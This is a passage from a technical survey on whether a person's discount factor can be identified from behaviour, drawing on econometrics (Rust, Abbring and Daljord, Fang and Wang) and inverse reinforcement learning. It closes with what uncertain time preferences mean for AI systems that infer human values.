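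Even the linear model barely narrows γ down. Changing it from 0.9999 to 0.98 or 0.999999 hardly affected the likelihood and the cost estimates, although the effective horizon is 50 months at 0.98 and a million months at 0.999999. Rust explains that a higher replacement cost and a lower γ have similar effects, since both make Zurcher postpone replacement. When Rust estimated γ instead of fixing it, the estimate drifted towards 1.

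Knowledge from outside the data rules out γ = 0. Rust calls the running costs implied by γ = 0 implausible, and Zurcher agreed that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage. Rust also showed him replacement rates predicted by different models. Zurcher chose curves that level off at 7% or 8% a month after 350,000 miles, whereas the myopic model predicts over 20% at 450,000. Few buses in the data had run even 300,000 miles, so these predictions could not be tested against the records alone. This is a reasonable way to rule out an extreme γ, but it works only because people have some idea of what running a bus costs.

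### Changing the future but not the present

Behaviour reveals γ if the observer can compare situations that differ only in what happens later. The earlier agent, which chooses between 5 now and 10 after five steps with β = 1 and γ_D = 0.9, waits 71% of the time, but only 18% of the time if the delay grows to ten steps. A learner that knows the immediate reward but assumes γ = 0.8 infers a later reward of about 18 from the 71%, and then predicts that the agent will wait ten steps only 4% of the time. The observed rates of 71% and 18% imply that the later reward is worth 5.90 after five steps and 3.49 after ten. The second value divided by the first must equal γ⁵, so γ is 0.9.

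The comparison works because the learner assumes that the later reward doesn't depend on the delay. According to Abbring and colleagues, experiments on time preference typically use the same idea by varying future payoffs while holding current ones fixed. Economists call this kind of assumption an exclusion restriction because it excludes some variable from the current reward.

Studies of real behaviour have to find such variation instead of creating it. *Identifying the Discount Factor* gives an example from Medicare's prescription drug insurance in the United States. Patients in the data paid 25% of the cost of their drugs while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost until total spending reached $5,726. A drug purchase presumably benefits a patient as much at $1,500 of spending as at $2,400. A patient who ignores the future would change behaviour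 only after crossing $2,510, while one who looks ahead would start to economise before that. Another study used a petrol station's reward points. If the points a driver has collected don't affect the benefit of filling up today, buying more often as a reward gets closer is a sign of discounting.

Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord, who wrote that paper, turned the intuition into an equation. Suppose that an action a gives the same current reward in two states s₁ and s₂, and that the reference action a₀ always gives zero. Write L(s) for the log-odds of choosing a over a₀, and D(s) for how much more future value a brings than a₀:

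L(s) = log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s)

D(s) = E[V(s′) | s, a] − E[V(s′) | s, a₀]

With α = 1, L(s) = r(s, a) + γ D(s) in each state. Subtracting one state from the other eliminates the unknown reward:

L(s₁) − L(s₂) = γ · [D(s₁) − D(s₂)]

The left side comes directly from the observed choices. The right side depends only on observable quantities and γ, so the learner can try every γ and keep the values that satisfy the equation.

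More than one value of γ may fit the same behaviour, contrary to a common belief among applied researchers. The difference in future value, D, also changes with γ, because V is itself a discounted sum. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, with three states and two actions, the log-odds differ by 0.04. D is about 0.12 at γ = 0.34 and about 0.04 at γ = 0.95, and multiplying either by its γ gives roughly 0.04. The agent may therefore be giving little weight to a large difference, with an effective horizon of one and a half steps, or a lot of weight to a small difference, with a horizon of 20 steps.

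Apart from degenerate cases, only finitely many values of γ can fit below any fixed bound less than 1. This is because the right side is a power series in γ, which can take the same value only finitely many times in that range unless it is constant. If the effect of the current choice disappears after the agent has taken the reference action ρ times, the series becomes a polynomial of degree ρ, and at most ρ values fit. Replacing a bus engine removes the effect of earlier choices in a single step, so γ would be unique. But the observer would need to know two mileages at which a bus costs the same to run, and Abbring and Daljord consider this questionable for Zurcher's buses.

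The method also can't estimate γ from choices that have no future consequences. A firm that can enter and leave a market for free, for instance, compares only this period's profit with zero. In addition, the calculation of V assumes that the reference action's reward is zero, or at least the same in every state. If that reward varies from state to state, the estimate of γ will generally be wrong.

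A false exclusion restriction is sometimes detectable because no γ satisfies the equation. But a wrong γ can also satisfy it exactly, and then the error can't be detected from the data. Using several restrictions helps, because the true γ must satisfy all of them, while a wrong γ that satisfies one equation will usually fail another.

Some restrictions on the reward don't help identify γ. For example, if the true reward depends only on the state, then for each positive γ some state-only reward fits the behaviour, so assuming a state-only reward leaves γ undetermined.

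### Final periods and terminal actions

A known end to the task provides an exclusion restriction. In the last period there is no future to consider, so choices reveal current rewards directly. If rewards don't change over time, any difference between those choices and the ones made in the same situation a period earlier must come from the agent's concern for future rewards.

Suppose a worker chooses each day whether to work or stay at home, and staying at home is worth zero. A day's work turns a novice into a trained worker. On the last day, novices work 27% of the time and trained workers 79%. The day before, novices work 50% of the time.

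1. The log-odds on the last day show that work itself is worth about −1 to a novice.
2. The log-odds on the day before are 0, so the prospect of being trained must add 1.
3. With −log π(a₀ | s) as the value of the last day, being trained is worth 1.56 and being a novice 0.31, a difference of 1.25.
4. The discount factor is therefore 1/1.25 = 0.8.

The equation has a single solution because it compares the last day with the day just before it. Comparing the last day with the one two days earlier would give a quadratic equation, which may have two solutions. Abbring and Daljord prove that, in general, the number of solutions is at most the number of periods between the earlier observation and the end. The data usually have to include the final period, and the assumption of constant rewards has to hold there. If people enjoy their last day at work for its own sake, that enjoyment will distort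 the estimate of their patience.

The option to end the task at any time can play the same role. When a firm leaves a market for good, its future value no longer depends on the state it was in. If the value of leaving is known, D itself contains no unknown discounting, and a valid exclusion restriction yields a single γ. Abbring and colleagues report that a terminal action can even identify the discount weight at each delay separately, without the assumption of exponential discounting.

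### Assuming the form of the reward

When the reward is a formula with only a few unknown parameters, there are fewer ways to compensate for a wrong γ. Komarova and colleagues proved in 2018 that parametric assumptions on the reward can determine γ without any exclusion restriction. In practice, this approach can be fragile. Rust's linear cost curve gave evidence about γ, but that evidence disappeared as the curve became more flexible.

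The result also depends on knowing the distribution of the noise in people's choices. *Identifying the Discount Factor* describes work by Norets and Tang, who kept the reward parametric but allowed the noise to deviate from the usual Gumbel distribution. A range of γ values then fitted, instead of just one. With almost no restriction on the noise distribution, every γ between 0 and 1 was possible. An IRL method that estimates γ with a simple reward formula and a Boltzmann or maximum-entropy model therefore relies on two assumptions that few people would defend as literally true.

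### The dispute over hyperbolic discounting

The problem gets harder if people are biased towards the present. With an extra factor b on all future rewards, the weights become 1, bγ, bγ², bγ³, … Hanming Fang and Yang Wang used such a model in 2015 to study women's decisions about mammography. Their agents may also be partly naïve, misjudging how biased they will be later, which adds a third unknown. Fang and Wang claimed that enough exclusion restrictions identify all three parameters and the rewards for almost all data sets the model can generate.

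Fang and Wang's proof compares the number of equations with the number of unknowns. When there are more equations than unknowns, a theorem from differential topology implies that the equations have no solution for almost all possible data sets. Since the model generated the data, the true parameters must be a solution, and Fang and Wang concluded that there is no other.

Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that the last step doesn't follow. The theorem covers almost all data sets, but the exceptions it allows include every data set that the model can produce. It is therefore silent about exactly the cases that matter. Two toy models make this clear:

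- Two measurements both equal an unknown a. They must agree, and together they reveal a.
- Three measurements all equal the sum of two unknowns, a₁ + a₂. There are more equations than unknowns here as well, but no data set ever reveals a₁ and a₂ separately.

Both models count as identified under Fang and Wang's definition, even though the second is never actually identified. The objection is sound, so the proof fails, but the parameters of the mammography model may still be identifiable in some other way.

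Abbring and colleagues later showed that, for sophisticated agents, only finitely many pairs of b and γ fit when there are two suitable exclusion restrictions. In simulations of a three-period model in which a single pair fits, they could estimate the product bγ precisely but not b and γ separately, because the two factors play nearly interchangeable roles in the equations. For example, a person who gives tomorrow a weight of 0.72 may have b = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, or b = 0.9 and γ = 0.8. Only the person's trade-offs between later dates would distinguish the two cases.

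Abbring and colleagues argue that exclusion restrictions poorly capture these trade-offs, which cause the preference reversals that distinguish present bias. They suggest looking for people who pay to restrict their own future choices, for instance by locking up their savings. A consistent exponential discounter has no reason to do that. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had yet based a formal identification method for these models on such behaviour.

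### Several demonstrators or several environments

In IRL, the corresponding idea is to observe the same reward function at work under different conditions. Cao and colleagues' result about two demonstrators with different known discount factors is one example. They also proved that one known discount factor and two environments can determine the reward up to a constant, if the transitions differ enough. The learner then has to find functions V₁ and V₂ that give the same reward in both environments:

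log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ E₁[V₁(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ E₂[V₂(s′)]

In a single environment, any V will do. The second environment rules out almost all of them.

Both results take the discount factors as given. A second environment can also help check an assumed γ, because a wrong value may leave the equations with no solution, as happened when the delay grew from five steps to ten. This check goes beyond what Cao and colleagues prove, and a wrong γ could still satisfy the equations for an unlucky pair of environments.

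Yao and colleagues treat the discount factors as unknown. Their two algorithms look for one reward function shared by all experts, plus a separate discount factor for each expert, that together reconstruct the experts' policies. They tested how well the learned reward carries over to other domains. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* says this work shows that the reward and the discount factors can both be identified from experts with different horizons. That claim is too strong in general, because different combinations of reward and discount factors can reconstruct the same policies, and in simple cases many do.

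In the three-state example, suppose one expert values the detour at 1.9 and another at 1.8. Discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9 explain this with rewards of 0 for entering s₁ and 2 for leaving it. But discount factors of 0.6 and 0.4 explain it just as well, with rewards of 1.6 for entering and 0.5 for leaving.

Larger environments provide more equations. With two experts and two actions in each state, there is still one more unknown than there are equations, even excluding the constant that no behaviour can reveal. With three actions, the equations can outnumber the unknowns. But having more equations than unknowns does not prove that the solution is unique, as the dispute over Fang and Wang's proof showed.

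Giwa and Lee proposed estimators of γ for IRL in 2021, including one that uses a marginal likelihood to estimate the discount factors of several experts. The non-identification result applies to any method of this kind. For a single expert, the likelihood can have a peak in γ only if the method excludes some of the rewards that would fit at other values. The estimate is then only as credible as the feature list, prior or neural network structure that excludes them.

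### Learning the bias and the reward together

Not knowing γ is a mild version of a wider problem, since the learner still knows everything else about how the agent makes decisions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) considered a learner that knows nothing in advance about how the agent makes decisions. They describe an agent as a reward function paired with a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's biases, including its time preferences. Behaviour reveals only the policy that the pair produces.

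For any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed policy, so behaviour alone rules out no reward at all. One might hope that the true explanation is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't select it, because three absurd explanations are always about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The agent is perfectly rational, and its reward is 1 for doing exactly what it does in each state and 0 for anything else.
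- The agent is perfectly anti-rational and always does the worst thing possible, and its reward is the negative of that one.
- The agent has no preferences, and its planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Given a program for the policy, describing any of the three absurd pairs takes only a few more lines. No pair that produces the policy can have a much shorter description than the policy itself, because running the planner on the reward generates the policy. The absurd pairs are therefore within a constant of the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is probably more complex, because it contains extra information about which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

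The constant depends on the programming language and could be large in practice, so the theorem doesn't show that every simplicity-based method will return one of these three answers. It does show that behaviour and a general preference for simplicity cannot justify the choice between them, so the learner also needs assumptions about what people want or how they err. Starting from an optimal planner is one such assumption, and Shah and colleagues' networks, which learned planning and rewards together, did far better with it.

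The theorem does not apply to the methods for estimating γ because they assume the planner is known except for one or two parameters and also restrict the reward. If those assumptions are right and include a correct reference reward, a sufficiently small error in the estimated γ causes only a small error in the reward.

### Current practice

Most recent work that joins the two fields fixes γ instead of estimating it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (November 2026 version) treats γ as known, explaining that learning it from choices would require additional assumptions or other sources of information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also specifies γ in the set-up.

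Rust rejected γ = 0 for Zurcher in 1987. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an August 2026 survey he co-authored, reports that researchers still often treat the discount factor as known and only sometimes estimate it along with the other parameters.

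## What follows for inferring human values when time preferences are unknown?

Behaviour alone seldom reveals the discount factor, so anyone inferring people's values usually has to get it from another source. Economists and psychologists have measured patience directly for decades, mostly by asking people to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. They report the results as annual discount rates. A person who is indifferent between $100 now and $120 in a year has a rate of 20%.

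### How impatient people are

*Time Discounting* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) collected estimates of discount rates from 42 studies. They ranged from −6% a year to infinity, and the range did not narrow over time. Very high rates tend to come from short delays. A study of money with delays of 3 to 29 days found rates above 3,600%, while one that asked about years of life, with delays of 6 to 57 years, found 0% to 3%. Estimates also depend on the statistical method. Three analyses of the same data on wages in dangerous jobs estimated workers' discount rate at about 11%, about 2%, and between 1% and 14%.

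The same person's discount rate also varies with the question. In a 1981 study by Richard Thaler, respondents wanted four times as much to wait a year for $15, but only a third more to wait for $3,000. People discount gains more steeply than losses, and many would rather pay a fine at once than later. Answers also depend on whether the choice is framed as a delay or a speed-up. People who expected a video recorder in a year would pay $54 on average to get it immediately, but people who expected it immediately wanted $126 to wait a year.

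*Estimating individual rates of discount* (Percoco and Nijkamp, 2009), a meta-analysis of 44 studies, found that a study's design has a decisive effect on its estimate of the discount rate. It concluded that these estimates transfer poorly between settings, so an average from the literature is not a good guide to how patient people will be in a new one.

Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, analysed 927 estimates from 56 experimental studies. The average discount rate was 80% and the median 37%. They argue that researchers tend to discard estimates near or below zero, which look implausible, but keep very high ones. They corrected for this with four methods, which gave averages between 15% and 33%, and they prefer 33% as the most conservative correction. The correction is uncertain because many experiments offer only larger sums for waiting and so cannot produce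 a negative rate. People were less patient about health than about money, and students were less patient than broader samples. Real and hypothetical rewards gave similar results.

Discount rates also vary a great deal within a single occupation. *Measuring farmer time preferences* (Wuepper, 2023) reviews studies of farmers in Europe and North America and finds an average rate of 23% a year, with large differences between studies and between farmers in the same study.

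Present bias, modelled as an extra factor b on all future rewards, also depends on the type of reward. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies and estimated b at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. Suppose a task costs 1 today and brings a benefit of 1.2 soon afterwards. The benefit is worth 1.13 if b is 0.94, so the person does the task, but only 0.9 if b is 0.75, so the person puts it off. A learner that estimates b from choices about money would therefore underestimate present bias in choices about food, exercise or effort.

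### From annual rates to γ

An annual rate ρ corresponds to a daily discount factor of γ = (1 + ρ)^(−1/365).

| Annual rate | Daily γ | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.99995 | 18,400 days (50 years) |
| 5% | 0.99987 | 7,500 days (20 years) |
| 15% | 0.99962 | 2,600 days (7 years) |
| 30% | 0.99928 | 1,400 days (4 years) |
| 80% | 0.99839 | 620 days (1.7 years) |

Annual discount rates of 5% and 30% are both well within the measured range. Their daily discount factors differ by only 0.0006, but the horizon at 5% is more than five times as long as at 30%. A reward ten years away keeps 61% of its weight at 5% and 7% at 30%.

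Suppose a person is indifferent between avoiding an effort with a disutility of 1 today and gaining a health benefit in ten years. If the person discounts at 30% a year, the benefit must be worth 13.8. A learner that assumes 5% infers a value of 1.6, which makes the person appear to care little about health. Limiting the size of rewards does little to reduce this error, since the distortion R_max · |1 − H_A/H_D| can reach 4.4 times R_max.

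The gap between two discount factors is hard to interpret without knowing the length of a time step. Annual discount rates of 5% and 30% give factors of about 0.95 and 0.77 with yearly steps, but about 0.9999 and 0.9993 with daily steps. A common default of γ = 0.99, applied to daily steps, implies an annual rate of about 3,800%.

The impatience measured by surveys of time preference is irrelevant to driving. Over five seconds, even a rate of 80% a year changes a reward's weight by less than one part in a million. If a driver seems to have a short horizon, the cause must be limited planning or attention, so the surveys don't help in choosing γ for driving. They matter for decisions that play out over months or years, such as saving, studying or medical treatment.

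### A measured rate is not yet a discount factor

In IRL, γ applies to reward, whereas most experiments measure how people trade money across time. Frederick and colleagues list several reasons why the two differ. If a second $100 is worth less to a person than the first, and they are indifferent between $100 now and $200 in a year, their annual discount rate for the enjoyment the money brings is below 100%. Inflation and the expectation of being richer later also raise measured rates, and borrowing limits can too. One study of air conditioner purchases found a rate of 39% for households with incomes under $10,000 and 8.9% for those with $25,000 to $35,000, although another study found no effect of income.

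Doubt about whether a later reward will arrive is especially hard for IRL to handle because it can look like discounting. Suppose a person discounts at 5% a year but sees a 20% chance that a payment due in a year will never come. The person will demand 1.05/0.8 = 1.31 times as much to wait, which looks like a discount rate of 31%. In an MDP, this risk belongs in the transition function. A learner that includes it in γ instead will discount rewards that are certain to arrive too heavily.

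Frederick and colleagues review an experiment in which 82% of people preferred 100 florins now to 110 in a month, but only 39% preferred the earlier payment when both had a 50% chance of arriving. They even suggest that for some studies, no pure time preference would remain after removing uncertainty and all other influences on measured discount rates. If so, the right γ for a patient person in an uncertain world could be close to 1, even if every survey reports a discount rate of 30%.

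### Inferring preferences from people who give in to temptation

A learner can also treat the discount parameter as another unknown to infer. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for naïve and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Its agents walk around a small map to find somewhere to eat. The choices include a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop, one of which is on the direct route to the café.

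To illustrate how the two kinds of agent behave, we can assume that a doughnut is worth 10, a meal at the café is worth 25, and the agent discounts by a factor of 1/(1+t).

| Destination | Value at the start | Value at the door of the second branch |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut branch, 3 steps | 10/4 = 2.5 | |
| Second branch, on the way to the café, 4 steps | 10/5 = 2 | 10 |
| Café by the direct route, 6 steps | 25/7 = 3.6 | 25/3 = 8.3 |
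| Café by a longer route that avoids the shops, 7 steps | 25/8 = 3.1 | |

The naïve agent sets off for the café by the direct route, reaches the second branch and stops for a doughnut. The sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the longer route. An optimal exponential discounter would do neither, because it would go to the nearer branch if it wanted a doughnut and directly to the café if it wanted the café.

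These odd routes are evidence about what the agent values. With the other numbers fixed, a noise-free naïve agent takes the first one only if the café is worth between 17.5 and 30. Below that range, the agent would go straight to the nearer doughnut branch, and above it, the agent would walk past the second branch without stopping. Using their model, Evans and colleagues similarly infer from the naïve route that either the agent's choices are very noisy, or it is naïve and prefers the café to doughnuts, but not by too much.

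The model computes a joint probability distribution over the value of each restaurant, the strength of discounting, the noise, the type of agent and its beliefs about which places are open. All of these have uniform priors over limited ranges. In the main test, the agent eats doughnuts on two of three trips and takes the long way to the café on the other. The model assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts, because the agent chose them more often, and can explain the café trip only as noise.

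Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of human judges. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. This is weak support because the 95% margin of error for 50 yes-or-no answers is about 14 percentage points, twice the margin in the paper, so the judges may have been evenly split. The closeness of 54% to 0.59 also means little, since 54% is a share of people and 0.59 is a degree of confidence.

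A larger experiment with 120 people gave clearer results. People who had seen earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café rated temptation, or the avoidance of it, as the best explanation of the odd routes. A separate group who had not seen those trips more often explained the routes by simple preferences or mistaken beliefs, such as not knowing about the nearer branch. The model ranked the same three explanations highest. So people do allow for temptation, but both they and the model need background information to infer it.

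The limited setting accounts for much of this result. Only restaurants have unknown values, so the model cannot infer that the agent enjoys walking towards the café, whereas a learner with an unrestricted reward function could attribute the gym member's behaviour to a liking for memberships. The human judges also didn't know what the agent "really" wanted, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human opinion.

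### Is impatience a value or an error?

Evans and colleagues define the agent's preferred restaurant as the one with the higher undiscounted value. In doing so, they treat impatience as an error in pursuing what a person values. Impatience may instead be part of what the person values, and behaviour cannot show which is the case.

Psychologists often treat present bias as an error. In *Time's Influence*, Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei (2026) review six time-related biases. They describe present bias as a tendency that often leads people to choose against their best interests, and they discuss ways to reduce it. But they found their studies by searching for the names of biases, so they assumed that present bias is a mistake and did not test this.

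Better evidence comes from what people do about their own impatience. Frederick and colleagues point out that a farsighted person may pour vodka down the drain to avoid drinking it tomorrow, whereas someone craving a drink rarely takes steps to ensure tomorrow's supply. Dieters often recognise, even while breaking their diets, that they are acting against their own interests. The farsighted view is also more stable. But the difference in planning is less decisive than it looks, because a person absorbed in the present has no reason to plan for tomorrow's drinking. The lack of such plans therefore doesn't show that the urge deserves no weight.

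One argument for treating time preferences as values is that people tend to keep them after someone points out the supposed mistake. Many people who make an error of logic accept the correction, but Frederick and colleagues argue that people who discount small sums more than large ones, or gains more than losses, usually stand by their choices. In one experiment, people were even more likely to treat small and large sums differently when they judged both together. In another, researchers explained that a falling salary, with suitable saving, would let people spend more in every year than a rising salary with the same total, but participants still preferred the rising one. On this view, such choices are anomalies only relative to a model that people have no special reason to follow.

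The vodka example involves a conflict, produced by present bias, between a person's plans and their later actions, whereas the salary and small-sum examples involve preferences that people hold on reflection. A person can discount at a steady 30% a year without reversing a plan, and evidence about temptation is no reason to call that person mistaken. It is therefore reasonable to treat b as an error when someone tries to overcome it, but to be much more cautious about correcting their γ.

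Each answer sets a different γ_E for a system that acts on the person's behalf:

- If impatience is a value, γ_E should equal γ_D. For someone with present bias, this still leaves open whether the plan or the later impulse should count.
- If only present bias is an error, the system should set b to 1 and keep the person's long-run γ.
- If all discounting is an error, γ_E should be 1, at least for tasks that end. Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's model of self-control, which Frederick and colleagues describe, contains a "planner" of this kind, who cares equally about the present and the future.

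Under all three answers, γ_A should still be the person's own discount factor, because it is used to explain the person's choices. Designers who think impatience is a mistake would defeat their purpose by using a patient γ for both learning and evaluation. The person who discounts at 30% and is indifferent between avoiding the effort and gaining the health benefit values the benefit at 13.8 before discounting. A system that evaluates options at a 5% rate should strongly recommend the effort, since 13.8 in ten years is then worth 8.5 today. But if the system also assumed 5% while learning, it inferred a benefit of 1.6, which is worth exactly 1 today, the same as avoiding the effort. It will therefore rate the two options equally, reproducing the impatience that its designers meant to correct.

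Correcting impatience therefore requires γ_E to differ from γ_A, and when they differ, even a learner with a perfect model of the person has no guarantee. The more a system is supposed to improve on people's choices, the more information it needs from other sources.

### Two readings of the risk

Skalse and Abate agree with Hong and colleagues that no model of human behaviour will ever be perfect, but the two groups draw opposite lessons. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues see reason for hope. They reason that inferring rewards from behaviour would seem "ill-fated" if tiny errors could be catastrophic, but that if better models of people reliably led to more accurate rewards, research on human behaviour would steadily make AI systems safer.

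The optimistic result is less reassuring given how widely measured time preferences vary. With daily steps, two actions, R_max = 1 and annual discount rates of 5% and 30%, Hong and colleagues' bound on the model error is about 24,000, which is too large to rule anything out. Their result does support measuring patience more accurately when only a few features of the reward are unknown, but Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that this can never be enough when the reward can be anything. Neither result establishes which case describes human values, but the pessimistic case is safer to assume for a system whose mistakes would be hard to reverse.

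### What a learner can do about it

The most cautious response is to use IRL only to predict or imitate people in familiar situations, and to plan with the γ the learner assumed. Researchers have tested this response with a wrong discount factor or horizon more than any other, and the losses were often modest. But a system restricted to imitation also copies people's impatience, so it can't help someone who wants more self-control.

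Researchers who need the reward itself can check how much it depends on γ by repeating the inference with several plausible values and keeping only the conclusions that hold for all of them. The running costs in Rust's study of bus engines would have failed this test. Researchers can also ask the person whether the implications are believable, as Rust did with Zurcher. These checks take little effort and are worth making, but they catch only errors that somebody can recognise. No published experiment appears to measure how often they expose a wrong discount factor.

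Asking people directly can provide information that their behaviour doesn't. Lazzati and Metelli treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the reward, so a demonstration, a comparison and a direct statement together leave fewer candidate rewards than any of them alone. The most useful questions here involve no delay. If the person says that the health benefit would be worth five times the effort with both today, their indifference when the benefit comes ten years later implies an annual discount rate of about 17%. This rate depends on the assumed form of discounting, since a present-bias factor of 0.75 would lower it to 14%.

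Questions about whole courses of events are less reliable. In Lazzati and Metelli's setting, the value of a course of events is the undiscounted sum of its rewards, so a person who discounts when comparing two of them will give answers that point to the wrong reward. Lazzati and Metelli do not test this, because their framework has no discount factor. Using average discount rates from the literature instead of asking the person is riskier still, because those averages transfer poorly between settings.

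A learner can also consider a range of discount factors, as Evans and colleagues do. This avoids false confidence, but more data will not necessarily narrow the range. When the reward is unrestricted, the learner's assumptions alone determine its uncertainty about γ. Evans and colleagues showed that a model with an unknown discount parameter produces more plausible inferences than one that ignores temptation, but they had no true reward to measure the improvement against.

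A system can sometimes make a decision despite uncertainty about γ. Suppose the person's discount rate is known only to lie between 5% and 30%, so the health benefit is worth between 1.6 and 13.8. A system that uses a 5% rate to evaluate outcomes must decide whether to recommend the same effort for the same benefit in 20 years. Recommending it leaves the person 0.4 worse off if the benefit is worth 1.6, while advising against it deprives them of a net gain of 4.2 if the benefit is worth 13.8. A rule that minimises the largest possible loss would therefore recommend the effort.

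Lazzati and Metelli propose this rule. Most existing methods instead pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one. When the output must be a reward function, the safest choice may not fit the data, because it lies between the candidates that do. If the largest possible loss is still too high, the designers should collect more information or accept a weaker guarantee.

For time preferences, the result depends heavily on which discount factors and rewards the designers consider possible. The rule also doesn't set γ_E, so the designers still have to choose it and decide whether they should respect or correct a person's impatience.
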